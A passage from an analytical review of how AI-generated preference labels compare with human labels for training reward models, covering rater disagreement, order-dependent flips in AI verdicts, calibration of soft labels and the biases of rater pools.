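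These margins are calculations, but an experiment supports the reasoning behind them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's early preference data after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of comparisons. The average margin shrank as more labels were swapped, halving at about 16% for one model and 33% for a larger one. However, the contradictory labels came from random swaps, not from people with different tastes.

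Dubois and colleagues' variability figures give a rough idea of how much disagreement hard AI labels remove in practice. Their crowdworkers varied about as much as a 73/27 vote, and a single GPT-4 prompt about as much as a 92/8 vote. Two labels for the same comparison would then differ 39% of the time with crowdworkers and 15% of the time with GPT-4, so about three-fifths of the disagreement disappears. This estimate assumes every comparison is equally contested. It also overstates how much human disagreement remains, because GPT-4's 15% doesn't reflect any difference between people.

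### Changing the raters and changing the order

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much human labels depend on who gives them, using MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison. The two experts gave different answers 50.1% of the time. Because they could also call a tie, this rate is not directly comparable to the 50% disagreement expected from two coin flips.

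Ties may account for most of the 50.1%. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a winner. When two people both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. If ties made up the same share of disagreements among MultiPref's experts, those experts named opposite winners on about 19% of comparisons.

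To compare experts with crowdworkers, Jha used only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two pools gave different answers on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, because comparisons with two unanimous pools are probably easier than most. The paper also reports 2.5%, using a rule that treats a divided pool as a tie. Both figures count the same 265 or so reversals, but the lower one divides them by all 10,461 comparisons in the dataset.

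Drawing different people from the same population could explain the whole 9.2%, so the figure doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If all four raters came from a single population that splits 82/18 on every comparison, then, leaving ties aside, the two pairs would name opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where the two raters in each pair agreed. The distinction hardly matters for what AI labelers remove, because changing the raters changed the labels either way.

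Changing the AI labeler reversed only 1.2% of the preferences in the legal dataset that Franzone and colleagues built. But a fixed rule picked the winners in that dataset, so the gap between 1.2% and 9.2% could come from the task as much as from the labelers.

Many of the human reversals cancelled out in the averages. Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref in the same order, although switching from one pool to the other typically moved a chatbot's win rate by about two points. Jha suspects that reversals would harm reward models more than rankings, because reward models train on individual labels, but did not test this. Reward models also average over similar comparisons, so the harm is probably smaller than one would expect from the 9.2% figure.

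Jha then had three open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, label up to 2,500 of the comparisons. All three sided more with the crowdworkers:

| AI labeler | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowdworkers | Verdicts that flipped when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

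The agreement figures cover only comparisons on which the model gave the same verdict in both orders. When Jha included the rest, the lean towards the crowdworkers shrank to two to four points, and for two of the three models it could have been chance. Jha suggests that the models may have learned the lean from crowdworkers' preference data, but could not check their training data.

The flips are much larger than the lean, and they are a different kind of variation from human disagreement. Two people may reach different verdicts because they want different things from an answer, but a model can reverse its own verdict just because response B now comes first. Changing the output format had a similar effect. When one model answered with a bare number instead of a structured record, it gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 comparisons. Of the verdicts that switched from one response to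 the other, 146 moved from A to B and only three from B to A.

Flips can, however, look like disagreement in a dataset. If a developer shows the responses in random order and takes one verdict, two labels for the same comparison will differ half as often as the verdicts flip, or 12% to 22% of the time for these models. InstructGPT's raters disagreed 27% of the time, so labels from the least stable model would look almost as divided, and the reward model would learn smaller margins from them. Flips might still be informative if they were more common on the comparisons that divide people, but Jha did not examine this.

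### How confident AI labelers are when people split

Soft labels can preserve the spread only if the labeler is less certain when people are more divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a standard prompt for AI labelers that allows a tie. The table gives how often the labeler named a winner:

| Type of comparison | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
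| Most raters called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters were divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |

The labeler often identified comparisons where people thought the two responses were about equally good, but it showed no sign of identifying those where people had strong and opposite preferences. When preferences were strong and opposite, it named a winner 76.0% of the time in MultiPref and 65.0% in HelpSteer2, slightly more often than when no rater opposed the winner.

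An AI labeler's probabilities contain a little more information about human disagreement than its verdicts do. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the spread in AI labelers' answers with the spread in people's. On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the correlation was weak in most set-ups and absent in one. On HelpSteer2, it was weak for helpfulness and correctness and absent for complexity and verbosity, even though length is one of the most common causes of disagreement in that dataset.

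A more encouraging result comes from *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), in which models and three human annotators answered questions about court opinions and dissents, with the option of replying that it was hard to say. Models gave that reply more often on the questions where the annotators disagreed. Models may be better at detecting disagreement about a legal text than disagreement about whether to use headings.

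The rate at which an AI labeler matches the human majority doesn't show how much disagreement the switch to AI labels removes. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56% of the time, while an AI labeler matched the human majority 72% of the time. A labeler that matched the majority every time would record none of the minority's judgments. Such comparisons can also be biased in the AI's favour. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of code and its documentation, and GPT-4-turbo seemed to do better than people on some contested items. But those items were selected because certain raters disagreed on them, so those raters were bound to agree poorly. When the researchers replaced the model with a person who had played no part in the selection, that person seemed to have the same advantage.

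AI labelers are poor at predicting where people disagree. That is a serious loss compared with having many human labels, but a much smaller one compared with how training actually used human feedback. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on every human label in MultiPref also failed to identify which comparisons were contested. Disagreement between raters only made those models less confident on all comparisons. A developer can get much of that effect from an AI labeler by lowering all its probabilities.

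Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, show how far this goes with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They measured the distance between the model's distribution of ratings and people's on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 0.83 means no overlap. The second column comes from dividing all the model's scores by a single number, chosen using human ratings. The third comes from their own method, which adjusts the model's internal calculations separately for each item:

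| Dataset | Unadjusted | One number for all items | Adjusted for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| HelpSteer3, preferences about code | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The single number gave about two-thirds of the improvement on HelpSteer2 and one-third on HelpSteer3. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable with so few raters per item. If people split 70/30 on an item and its three raters happened to agree, a forecast of exactly 70/30 would still be 0.34 away from the raters' answers.

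A better approach may be to ask the model what share of people would choose each answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* compares this with sampling the model's own verdict ten times. On the items that divided people most, asking for the share came closer to the real split in 98% of the matched tests. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did better than ordinary chat models in only 18% of them, so developers who choose the strongest reasoner as their labeler may get a worse estimate of how people disagree.

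Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Fallback to Frontline* that AI estimates of a group's judgments can be quite accurate. They asked GPT models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, then compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, one AI estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments. Step-by-step reasoning could make the estimates worse, because models drifted from predicting people's reactions to applying a definition of toxicity. The test used 120 online comments, and reactions to chatbot responses may be harder to predict.

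Developers can also train a labeler to report vote shares, even with only one vote per comparison. Li and colleagues trained one version of Gemma-2-9B on 50,000 comparisons with one vote each and another on 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each. The typical error in the predicted share was 28 points for the first and 31 for the second, compared with 34 for the untrained model's own probabilities. The two versions also used different training methods, so the number of comparisons may not explain the whole difference. More importantly, the votes came from Google's Gemini playing a range of personas, not from people.

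### One labeler's bias and many raters' biases

Even a labeler that is well calibrated overall can be wrong about particular kinds of comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that when raters were divided between a response that did what the user asked and one that refused, the AI labeler preferred the compliant response in 68% of comparisons and the refusal in 18%, and called the rest ties. An AI labeler's lean affects all of its labels in the same direction, whereas labels from raters who disagree about refusals partly cancel in the reward model.

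Amin and colleagues give a formula that separates the two kinds of error. If k estimates have an average bias of μ, a variance of V and a correlation of γ between their errors, the expected squared error of their average is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as the number of estimates grows. In the 70/30 example, the votes of randomly chosen people are unbiased and uncorrelated, and V is 0.21, so one person's vote has an expected squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of the vote share. An AI label of 0.9 is always 20 points too high, so its squared error is 0.04.

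On a single comparison, the AI label is therefore much more accurate than one person's vote. But the average of six people's votes is more accurate than the AI label, and with 1,000 votes the typical error falls to 1.4 points. The AI label stays 20 points too high however many comparisons are labelled. A reward model trained on one human label per comparison can also benefit from averaging if it treats the comparisons as similar.

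Using several AI labelers helps less than using several independent judges would, because the AI labelers' errors are correlated. Kohli found 319 sentence pairs on which nine models all gave the same answer. That answer differed from the human majority on 9.1% of these pairs, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Real rater pools were not random samples of the population and had shared biases of their own. Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to reward evasive answers when judging harmlessness. OpenAI's early raters preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the original. Pooling the labels did not remove the bias in either case, because most of the raters had it.

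Small pools also limit how much raters' individual tastes can cancel out. About 20 people supplied some 80% of Anthropic's labels. Suppose 20 raters are drawn at random from a population that splits 70/30. If they contribute equally and each always follows a fixed taste, the typical error in the pool's vote share is 10 points, however many comparisons each person judges. With InstructGPT's 40 or so raters, it would be 7 points. Screening can add to the error. If selecting raters who agree with the researchers produces a pool that splits 85/15, the labels will be about 15 points off, which is not much better than the 20-point error of an AI label of 0.9.

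The AI labeler's disadvantage is therefore smaller than a comparison with 1,000 independent voters suggests, and a well-calibrated labeler could do better than a badly chosen pool of raters. But AI labels may remove more spread across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic hired different people, whose biases could have differed. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so developers who use different AI labelers may still give their chatbots similar biases.

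The flips, the reversals between pools and the rates at which AI labelers name a winner are measurements. The margins of 0.85 and 2.20, the loss of three-fifths of the disagreement and the 10-point error of a 20-person pool are calculations that depend on simplified assumptions about how people vote. No study has yet compared the two kinds of label directly. Such a study would train one reward model on single labels from randomly assigned people and another on AI soft labels for the same responses, then check both sets of margins against a large human vote. Dubois and colleagues came closest, but they compared the quality of the resulting chatbots and how it declined under heavy optimisation. The 500 comparisons in *Artificial Hivemind*, each with 25 human judgments, could serve as the test set. With 25 votes, the share for any one comparison would be uncertain by about nine points, but the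 average over all 500 would be precise enough to show whether AI labels make a reward model too confident.
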